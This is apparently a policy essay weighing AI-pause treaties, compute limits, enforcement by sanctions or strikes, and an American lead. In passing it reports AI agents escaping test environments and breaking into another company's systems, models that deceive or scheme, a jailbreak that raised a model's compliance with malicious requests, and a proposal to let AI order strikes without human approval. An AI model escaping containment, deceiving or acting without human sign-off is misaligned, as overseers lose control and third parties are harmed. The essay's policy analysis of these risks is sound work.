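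Limiting compute would not by itself stop researchers from finding better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models. About half could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was among those that took the least compute.

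These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the innovations took more compute than the estimates show. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required roughly doubled each year. Barnett projected that the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. A limit on compute might then slow research more than it would have in the past, but 1,000 chips would still be a small fraction of any hidden stock discussed so far.

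A small project may gain less from a new method than a large one does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most past gains in efficiency depended on scale, and that they have helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. The scale-dependent gains it identifies came from two changes, the move from an older design to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A covert project could read about such a method and still gain much less from it than the inspected data centres would. That makes the lower rows of the table less likely but does not rule them out, because the next important method might work well on a small scale.

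### Plan A's open research

Plan A would make AI more capable mainly through larger training runs and would discourage new algorithms, to limit how much covert projects learn from published research. The two governments would decide together which methods are too dangerous to use. When companies do improve their software, regulators would steer them towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for a particular chip.

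The plan's designers also expect openness to slow research, because a company that must publish a discovery can't profit from keeping it secret. One critic replied that the company would still benefit from being first to use it. Another pointed out that researchers like to publish, so openness might attract them. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project's online discussion, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found the second argument compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

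Some participants doubted that regulators could do it. In one participant's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time an overworked American regulator with 200 staff raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it makes models more likely to scheme. The regulator takes another month to alert the president, who is busy with other disputes. The participant thought that such a system would at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. The scenario is hypothetical, but chip audits would not prevent the failure it describes.

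A more fundamental objection is that the next breakthrough may not need much compute. One critic, drawing on an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes, thought that academics working with small models would probably discover a far more efficient way for machines to learn. Once they published it, tens of thousands of people might be able to train a superintelligence, and hidden clusters far too small to matter today would become dangerous. The critic wanted governments to restrict the publication and teaching of advanced AI research, as they do for some military radar and nuclear weapons technology.

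In reply, one defender of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which roughly matches the study of past gains. Kokotajlo, who also defends the plan, was open to stricter controls if governments wanted them, but warned that limiting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another reply was that secrecy would not stop the two governments from using the method covertly.

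The first reply relies on the past, but the objection is about a method unlike earlier ones. The other two replies are better arguments against secrecy than for thinking Plan A could cope with such a method. Restricting publication would at least delay the discovery and leave fewer people able to exploit it. But if the method were efficient enough, a treaty based on counting chips would fail whether or not the research was public.

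Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once ordinary university hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few computers. It treats this as a reason to finish the work within a few decades. Barnett, by contrast, concludes that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months will probably need some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and a secret programme might struggle to recruit leading scientists unnoticed, because few people can advance the frontier. That safeguard would weaken if AI systems could do the research.

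Openness also builds up a stock of methods that companies have published but are not allowed to use. Forethought points out that a government breaking the treaty could adopt all of them almost at once. A covert project could do the same, though on fewer chips.

### Limiting the supply of chips

If growing compute makes a treaty harder to keep, governments could cut chip production. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed a variant, "Plan A*", in which algorithms would improve more slowly because researchers would have much less compute. The participant thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One Plan A author ranked the variant among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

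Limiting the supply of chips would address the cause of Gan's result. In the simple formula, the catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows. If total compute stayed constant, the catch-up time would too, and governments would not need to distinguish so carefully between hidden chips and diverted ones. Supporters of this approach also stress that factories are easier to inspect than ideas.

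Forethought suggests a similar exchange: ban new data centres and chip factories, then let AI become more capable gradually through better software. The two main drawbacks it gives are that software, unlike chips, leaks to covert projects, and that relying on better software may be a less safe way to reach powerful AI. A large model that reasons in ordinary language is easier to oversee than a smaller one that reasons in numbers people can't read. Developers could reduce the leaks by improving security and choosing methods that work only at large scale or on particular chips.

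Even so, Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later if software turns out to be the more dangerous route, but if they build data centres first and then find they cannot monitor them, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

Another participant wanted to go further and destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make the most advanced ones. Rebuilding these and training new frontier models might take 10 to 20 years, so a country that abandoned the treaty could not quickly resume the race. The same participant estimated that most AI chips fail after about five years, so any hidden stock would also shrink over time.

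The author who replied thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project could keep improving its algorithms while everyone else made no progress. By 2040, its algorithms might be 10 or 100 times more efficient than in 2030, and it might be a few years from automating AI research. Efficiency would have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 per year, roughly the rate in the second row of the table above, which halves the time that a project with 500,000 H100e needs. A project whose chips were failing would take longer.

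The choice between these plans depends largely on which kind of cheating is harder to stop. If inspectors can reliably monitor declared data centres but may miss a few hidden ones, a covert project falls further behind as Plan A's compute grows and its ceiling rises. If they can trace nearly every chip but cannot tell quickly what the chips are doing, each new data centre shortens the time they have to respond, and a limit on supply is safer. Verification in 2026 is closer to the second case, because the tools for inspecting what chips are doing are unfinished. That favours slowing the growth of compute at least until those tools work.

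## What follows when cheating is found or the treaty ends

Finding a secret training programme makes people safer only if the government that finds it can respond effectively in the time left, and if its rival believed beforehand that it would respond. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation. The assessment separated collecting information from judging how much the cheating matters and from having countermeasures ready in time.

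A deadline for detecting violations that is short enough early in a pause can be too long later. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating 12 months into a pause catches up 8.6 months later. If the treaty only requires inspectors to find violations within a year, they could meet that deadline by finding this one in its tenth month, after the follower had caught up.

### Restarting development

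The compliant country's simplest response is to resume its own training. It doesn't need to know where the secret programme is, and it already has the chips. But it will restart only if it expects to do better by racing than by waiting. By then the money it spent on monitoring is gone and no longer matters. Gan shows that restarting pays when

chance of surviving a race × value of the control recovered > extra development cost + added risk × value of survival.

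In Gan's example, the country has a 60% chance of surviving the race, and if it survives, it recovers half of the control. That half is worth 2, so the expected gain from racing is 1.2. Developing at full speed costs 0.6 more than waiting. Racing also lowers the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and survival is worth 1, so this adds 0.2 and brings the total loss to 0.8. The threat to restart is believable because the gain is larger than the loss.

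The left side consists entirely of strategic control. A government that cared only about survival would keep waiting, because restarting doubles the risk to the world in this example. People worried about existential risk should therefore want the threat to restart to be believable but never carried out. If a lone secret programme is more dangerous than a race, as critics of a treaty fear, control and safety no longer conflict, because restarting would recover control and also make the world safer.

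The model probably makes the discovery of cheating look more final than it would be. A cheater in the game cannot stop once it has started, so a restart always leads to a race. Real governments could restart, bargain and then both stop again. Gan also expects a repeatedly renewed agreement to be easier to sustain, because a cheater would lose the benefits of future cooperation.

### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

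A government that considers a race extremely dangerous has a strong reason to sign a treaty, but its threat to restart the race if its rival cheats is weak. With the other inputs in the example unchanged, the leader gains more than it loses by restarting only if the risk from a race is below about 53%. At 80%, the risk in Gan's simulations, the leader would recover 0.4 and lose 1.2 by restarting, so it would rather wait. A rival that understood this could cheat without fearing a restart, however good the inspections were.

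In Gan's recalculation of the game with the simulated risks, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months, the threat to race becomes believable, and the treaty can then hold until month 10.4. As a race becomes less dangerous, the countries gain less by avoiding one and will pay less for monitoring. Growing compute also shortens the time they have to respond.

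In Gan's low-danger variant, a race carries a 28% risk, which is low enough to make the threat believable from the first day. But the lower risk also makes cooperation worth so little that the countries almost immediately stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring.

| Case | Risk of a race at the start | Threat is believable from | Treaty can hold until | With monitoring at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
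| Simulated risks, high danger | 80% | Month 6.1 | Month 10.4 | – |
| Gan's illustrative example | 40% | The start | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| Simulated risks, low danger | 28% | The start | Month 0.1 | Month 5.3 |

The middle row does best partly because Gan chose its inputs separately, including the risks from compliance and from a lone advance, so it does not show that a medium level of danger is ideal for a treaty. All the dates rest on invented values for survival and control. The problem in the top row applies more widely, because a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the country making it. During the first months of such a treaty, something other than the prospect of a race would have to deter cheating.

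### Complaints and sanctions

In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the response to suspected cheating starts with a complaint. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The governing council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

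The timetable is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which allows up to ten days for the first explanation. However, the council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. Unless negotiators exclude the accused country from that vote, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

Sanctions are less likely than an attack to start a war, but they cannot remove chips that a covert project already has, and they may take effect too slowly to stop it. The United States has less left to withhold because it already restricts China's access to advanced chips, while China could restrict exports of rare earths and other goods in which it leads.

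Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how severe sanctions would have to be if they were the only response. A successful cheater gains 0.7 over a compliant country, so the expected penalty must be at least 0.7 to deter cheating. If inspectors had a 49% chance of finding the programme in time, sanctions would have to reduce the cheater's payoff by at least 1.4, nearly half the value of the breakout. A government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power might accept a very large economic loss.

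### Sabotage and military strikes

If sanctions fail, or there is no time to try them, Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. A country could act on credible evidence without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. The country would have to publish its reasons, name the targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties, including the target if it had signed, would agree in advance not to retaliate.

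Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

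Unlike the United States and China, none of these targets had nuclear weapons. A government may also not honour a promise to treat an attack on its data centres as legitimate once the attack has happened. North Korea may be a better guide to what happens when a determined government can threaten serious retaliation. It left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006, came under United Nations sanctions and kept its programme.

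An attack might still be less dangerous than the alternatives. Suppose a strike were certain to end the secret programme and return both countries to compliance. With the risks in Gan's example, it would be safer than a resumed race if its chance of causing an existential catastrophe through war were below one in three, and safer than doing nothing if that chance were below 11%. These limits would be lower if the strike might fail. They would be much higher if a lone secret programme were almost certain to end in disaster, which helps explain why people who believe that are willing to consider strikes.

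Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence from 2025, does not depend on a treaty. Under MAIM, a country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Its proponents think the leading AI powers are already in this position. If so, fear of sabotage should be restraining the race now, yet the US and China have both continued to expand frontier AI since 2025. Proponents could reply that neither has yet made an open bid for dominance, but this makes it harder to say what would trigger an attack.

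Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than deterrence over AI. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one critic pointed out that radar can detect missile launches, and that each nuclear power knows the other can see them. No comparable signal marks the start of a dangerous advance in AI. The critic compared identifying one to relying on a panel of quarrelsome experts to decide whether missiles might be in the air. The same problem applies to MAIM and to any treaty that allows strikes on the basis of "credible evidence".

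Even with good evidence of a violation, the attacker may blame the wrong party. Chinese companies use a lot of computing power in other countries, so a forbidden training run in Southeast Asia might belong to the Chinese state, a private firm or another customer. An attack on the data center would also be an attack on a third country.

Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage can be hard to recognise. A cheater might not realise that its rival had punished it, and the sabotage would then delay the project without deterring anyone. A compliant country might also mistake a routine failure for an attack and retaliate. Small or scattered projects are hard to destroy because the attacker has to find every important site. Strikes are therefore most useful against a few big data centres, whose owners have the most to lose and are probably the best able to retaliate.

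### Destroying both countries' data centres

Plan A would put each country's data centres within the other's reach so that they would be easier to destroy. According to Forethought, the United States would keep nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, and their chips would need messages from the United States. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop the violator's chips and destroy its data centres, knowing that it would probably lose its own data centres too.

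The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Forethought argues that its resemblance to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it could stop the compliant side from punishing the cheater, and the treaty depends on that side being willing to punish.

The punishment would also be extremely expensive. A country that lost only its data centres could rebuild them quickly with its chip factories and robots, so the punishment would have to destroy those too, and in Plan A's later years they make up most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that a future president would destroy so much wealth to stop a violation, particularly if public fear of AI had faded.

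China would have another reason to hesitate, because a round of strikes would widen the American lead in compute. On Forethought's figures, the United States would have less than twice as much compute as China by 2040. Each country would keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If everything else were destroyed, the American advantage would rise to ten to one. An American government that had cheated could also have copied its new model elsewhere before the strike. On the same figures, the American threat is more believable than the Chinese one, because the United States would improve its relative position by carrying it out.

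The critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion worried that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might destroy both countries' compute if its economy depended less on chips than America's did, and an unstable American president might do so on impulse. The critic also objected that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling smaller disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The president and Xi bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

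A member of the plan's team replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The member also argued that openness backed by the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true, but a government asked to make its economy vulnerable to a rival would probably want more definite rules first.

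Withholding the messages that chips need to keep running would be a better first response than bombing, because a government could undo it after a false alarm. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option, in which new chips would need regular approval from several countries. But a cheater might secretly disable such controls, so inspectors would have to keep testing them.

The process may also be too slow. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, an accused country could take about six days to explain itself and admit inspectors, even if the council decided instantly. That delay is reasonable if a cheater needs months to catch up, but it would use up almost half the available time if an intelligence explosion took two weeks, as one might by 2033 under Plan A.

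Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. The threat would be more credible because human hesitation could not stop the strike, but people would lose their last chance to notice a mistake. Governments worried about losing control of AI would have particular reason to refuse.

### How long a treaty might last

A treaty can end even if nobody cheats. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for roughly three decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

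A handful of treaties cannot establish how long an AI agreement would last, but the range matters a great deal for the two main designs:

| Chance that the treaty ends each year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 40% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | Almost never |

The upper row shows roughly what to expect if AI treaties lasted about as long as the US-Russian limits, and the lower row if they were as fragile as the Iran deal. Even the more durable treaty would probably fail before a 30-year halt was over. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the parties should finish what they need the treaty for within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues would prefer a halt that lasts as long as alignment takes, though they accept that a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially.

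The comparison with nuclear arms may also be too optimistic. Each country kept enough warheads under START to deter the other, so neither faced immediate defeat when the limits ended. An AI treaty would leave large data centres ready to resume training, and a short lead might matter much more than it would with warheads.

The MIRI draft tries to slow this down by requiring 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing country would have to surrender its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it could still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms might restrain a smaller country, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to leave on such terms, and a government determined to race would have little reason to give notice.

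### What a collapse leaves behind

A treaty that ends early leaves the world with more safety knowledge than before, but also with more chips and more organisations able to use them. Gan's simulations suggest that the knowledge matters more. If both sides comply until the end, a treaty that collapses after 12 months has the same effect in the model as a planned 12-month pause, which lowers the risk from 80% to 27%.

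That comparison already includes the growth of compute during the pause. By Gan's formulas, if the treaty ends after three years, the leader's takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to less than four. But the model assumes that a faster takeoff is not in itself more dangerous. The last column below shows how many times more dangerous the extra speed would have to make development over the whole period for a treaty that collapses to be no better than an immediate race.

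| Treaty ends after | Growth in compute | Takeoff period after the restart | Increase in danger that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5 times |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 23 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 69 times |

These large margins depend on Gan's generous assumptions. If the first country to finish does not end the danger from the other's programme, the margin after 24 months falls from 23 times to about three times. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, less than a doubling of the danger would cancel the benefit of a 12-month pause. If the research produces nothing useful, the countries would come out of a collapsed treaty with extra chips and no safety gains.

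Forethought compares those chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city to help control an approaching fire. Plan A would build up far more of them than Gan's three-year pause would, along with published but forbidden methods. If the deal collapsed, either country might race just because it feared the other would finish first, perhaps within days.

After a collapse, having more competitors could cancel the benefit of safer methods. Two projects that each carried an independent 20% risk of catastrophe would have a combined risk of 36%. If a treaty halved the risk from each project but left five able to race when it collapsed, the combined risk would be 41%. China would also be in a stronger position to win the race than before Plan A. Forethought still thinks the plan lowers the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

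How much the stored-up compute matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. In that case, even a treaty that will probably collapse is worth trying. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the treaty could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

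Governments can keep most of the knowledge without accumulating as much compute. The MIRI draft would let the council limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth, to stop a country from stockpiling chips and racing after it withdraws. In Gan's model, if compute did not grow during the pause, the takeoff period after a collapse would still last about 18 months, however long the treaty had held. The countries would then race at the original speed, with whatever they had learned about safety during the pause.

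## Whether one country's lead would be safer than a treaty

If the United States distrusts a treaty, it could stay ahead of China and use some of its lead to slow down and work on safety, without asking China for a promise in return. This plan has serious supporters, and it would probably be less dangerous than a race without limits. A treaty could therefore be safer than a race but still more dangerous than an American lead used this way.

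### What the lead would be for

The Trump administration mostly wants speed. Its AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, calls an American victory imperative. In late September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite the progress at Xi's state visit (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Some commentators share the president's view, including Leavy (2026), who praises his instincts on the race in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

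The plan that Leavy attacks comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Amodei wants a lead so that American companies can afford to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
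3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that the essay allows democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says the industry must slow down. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

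The AI Futures Project would keep the American lead as a fallback. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Lifland would have it resume research only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

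### What an American lead might prevent

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* makes the fullest case for a lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their control. AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. Amodei also fears that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily. If permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, a lead that prevents it lowers existential risk even if it does nothing for alignment.

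Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies test less and governments hesitate to regulate. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their export controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models.

Its third argument is that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. However, this test measures resistance to misuse, not a developer's ability to control its own systems.

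American companies have a poor record of controlling their AI agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misconduct by its agents. Amodei cites the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down, and says that similar but milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

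Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants governments to restrict. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its estimate of a 12–24 month lead needs checking against other evidence.

A lead has one clear advantage over a treaty because it does not depend on China keeping its word. The United States would not need to inspect Chinese data centres or wait for unfinished monitoring technology. But if it planned to use up that lead by slowing down, it would still need to know how far behind China was. A covert Chinese project could overtake the United States during the slowdown, just as it could under a treaty, and without a treaty China would have no duty to admit inspectors.

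### How long the leader can pause alone

The strongest support for relying on one country's lead comes from Gan's simulations. In them, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the freed compute into safety research, the risk of catastrophe is 29%, close to the 27% for a pause that both countries keep. The leader could therefore get almost all of the benefit of a one-year treaty by pausing alone.

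The leader cannot extend the pause, because the follower would then overtake it. Two countries that pause together can continue for another year and reduce the risk to about 7%. Lifland also argues, without a model, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Even 12 months may be an overestimate, because it depends on the follower's own research running at only 13% of the leader's speed when the two have equal capability. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast, so the Chinese company would work at 53% of the American company's speed. By Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, a six-month lead would then allow a pause of less than eight months, and any copying would shorten it. When the pause ended,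 the leader would also be level with a rival about half as fast as itself, instead of one about an eighth as fast.

A slower takeoff also makes a pause by one side less effective. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the leader's best option is to pause for a year starting around month 15, but the risk is still 49%.

The leader also has to use the time for safety research. If it gives the freed compute to customers instead, a 12-month pause leaves the risk at 71%. Amodei argues that an extra year or two would be useful now because current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. In 2023, when some people first called for a pause, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these behaviors.

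### Domestic rules while the rival races

A government could regulate its own companies instead of pausing them. Gan tests several rules for the leader while the follower continues at full speed:

| Rule for the leader | Risk to the world |
|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% |
| Slow down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 87% |
| Spend 25% of compute on safety, taken from customers | 57% |
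| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Pause for 12 months and fund safety research | 29% |

If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would lower its own risk from 75% to 65%, and the restriction to older models would lower it to 68%. But both measures raise the risk to the world when there is a rival, because the less careful follower catches up late in takeoff. The follower's systems then account for 47 percentage points of the risk under the ceiling and 36 under the restriction to older models, compared with 13 in an ordinary race.

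Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule of the second kind, since it would stop companies from using their newest model for AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days might be too short to have the effect Gan finds, and Amodei would combine it with testing and outside evaluators. Even so, a rule that slows only American companies, mainly in the last months before superintelligence, could make the world less safe if China is close behind.

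Taking the compute for safety research from customers is less dangerous. The leader's other research continues at full speed, so it keeps its lead, and the risk falls by 23 percentage points. This suits the United States, whose main advantage is in chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's compute. If American companies answered fewer custom requests to do more safety research, they would lose revenue but keep their lead.

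None of these rules does much to reduce the risk from the follower's own systems. If both countries finish, the 25% safety requirement leaves the risk at 99%. The leader's 12-month pause leaves it at 94%, or at 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. A leader therefore has good reason to share its safety methods while guarding the rest of its research, though the two are often hard to separate.

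### Making the lead longer

The United States could try to hold China back with export controls or better security. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants governments to act against chip smuggling, the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks", in which a company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them.

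Gan estimates how much such measures would lengthen the leader's pause. The first two changes in the table represent hardware controls, and the third represents better protection of research:

| Change | Longest pause by the leader | Risk after that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| The follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| The follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
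| Methods spread half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most, but small changes differ little in their effects. A 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the lead. Gan does not estimate what any of these changes would cost or whether governments could achieve them.

Anthropic's target is much more ambitious than anything in the table. Suppose China stayed 12 months behind the United States and, as in Gan's main example, got 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. By Gan's equations, this would require methods to spread about 60% more slowly than in that example and China's own research to be about 29% slower. The United States could then pause for about 23 months. A 24-month lead would allow a pause of about three and a half years, but it would require diffusion to be 87% slower and Chinese research 65% slower.

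An American lead of one or two years could therefore achieve most of what a treaty would, if the United States used all of that time for safety, but such a lead would be hard to get and keep.

Theft is the most obvious way for the United States to lose its lead. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or copy secret methods overnight, and says that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security. Even after a theft, China would have fewer chips, so the United States could run perhaps nine times as many copies of an equally capable model. That is a considerable economic and military advantage, but it would not let American companies pause while China trained a stronger model.

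Katzke and Futerman doubt that any security would be good enough, since even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely might drive away the best researchers. Gathering everything in a few secure sites would also make the project easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack.

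### When a lead looks like a threat

That possibility creates a dilemma for any country that seeks superintelligence alone. If its rival can steal the research, the lead disappears. If it can't, the rival may decide to attack before the project finishes. Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
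- The United States hides how close it is, which is unlikely given the power, chips and staff involved.
- China believes it has a good chance of winning, which means a close race with no time to spare for safety.

The third condition is the most awkward for Amodei's plan, because a lead long enough to allow a careful slowdown is also long enough to convince China that it will lose. Bauschard similarly argues that Beijing could see "a closing window" in what Washington considers a safety margin. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

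This reasoning assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman distinguish seeking such a weapon from seeking a general technological advantage over China, which the United States has done for years without provoking an attack. A lead in chips or commercial AI might cause no more alarm than it does now. But Anthropic writes of "locking in" a lead, and Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials who read such statements have little reason to assume that the lead is only for safety research.

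*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, considers a national project in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. It rates the risks of loss of control, war and permanent bad government as high, and the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low. For a coordinated halt, it rates the risk of bad government as medium and the other three as low. These are the judgements of a group that favours a halt, and they apply better to an all-out race than to Amodei's slower plan.

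### Trusting the leader to slow down

A US lead would remove the need to trust China, but everyone would have to trust the United States to slow down. Amodei accepts that being ahead lets a company set a better example but also speeds up the whole field. A government that has spent years warning about China may find it hard to tell its companies to stop for 12 months while China catches up.

Suppose the United States either uses its lead for the full 12-month pause, which leaves a 29% risk, or keeps racing, which leaves an 80% risk. Suppose also that a 36-month treaty carries a 2.3% risk if both countries comply, as in Gan's simulation, and a 90% risk if one side secretly makes an advance that the other never responds to. The treaty has the lower expected risk if the chance that both comply is higher than the figure in the last column.

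| Chance that the US uses its lead to pause | Expected risk with a US lead | Treaty is safer if the chance that both comply is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | above 70% |
| 50% | 55% | above 40% |
| 20% | 70% | above 23% |
| 0% | 80% | above 11% |

Someone who is certain that Washington would use its lead to pause should prefer the lead unless compliance with a treaty is quite likely, but someone who expects Washington to race should prefer even a treaty that will probably fail. The 90% risk assigned to an unanswered secret advance is a pessimistic assumption. If that risk were 40%, a treaty would need only a 29% chance of compliance to be safer than a lead that Washington was certain to use to pause. If there were a 50% chance that Washington would race instead, the treaty would be safer at any chance of compliance.

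So far, little suggests that the United States would use its lead to pause for a full year. The White House accord is voluntary, and Amodei's legislation is still a proposal. Anthropic's six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company that competes with other American developers, but it is only about an eighth as long as the pause Gan simulates.

### Using a lead to get a treaty

The United States could pursue a lead and a treaty together. IFP recommends preserving American leadership, for example by making it easier to build data centres at home, and using the dialogue with China to prepare for verification. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls, and Anthropic thinks talks about safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

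Good security supports both policies, because a follower that learns less from the leader takes longer to catch up. That gives the leader more time to pause alone and to respond if a treaty partner cheats. Security fits the MIRI draft, which restricts research, better than it fits Plan A, which would have developers publish nearly all their methods.

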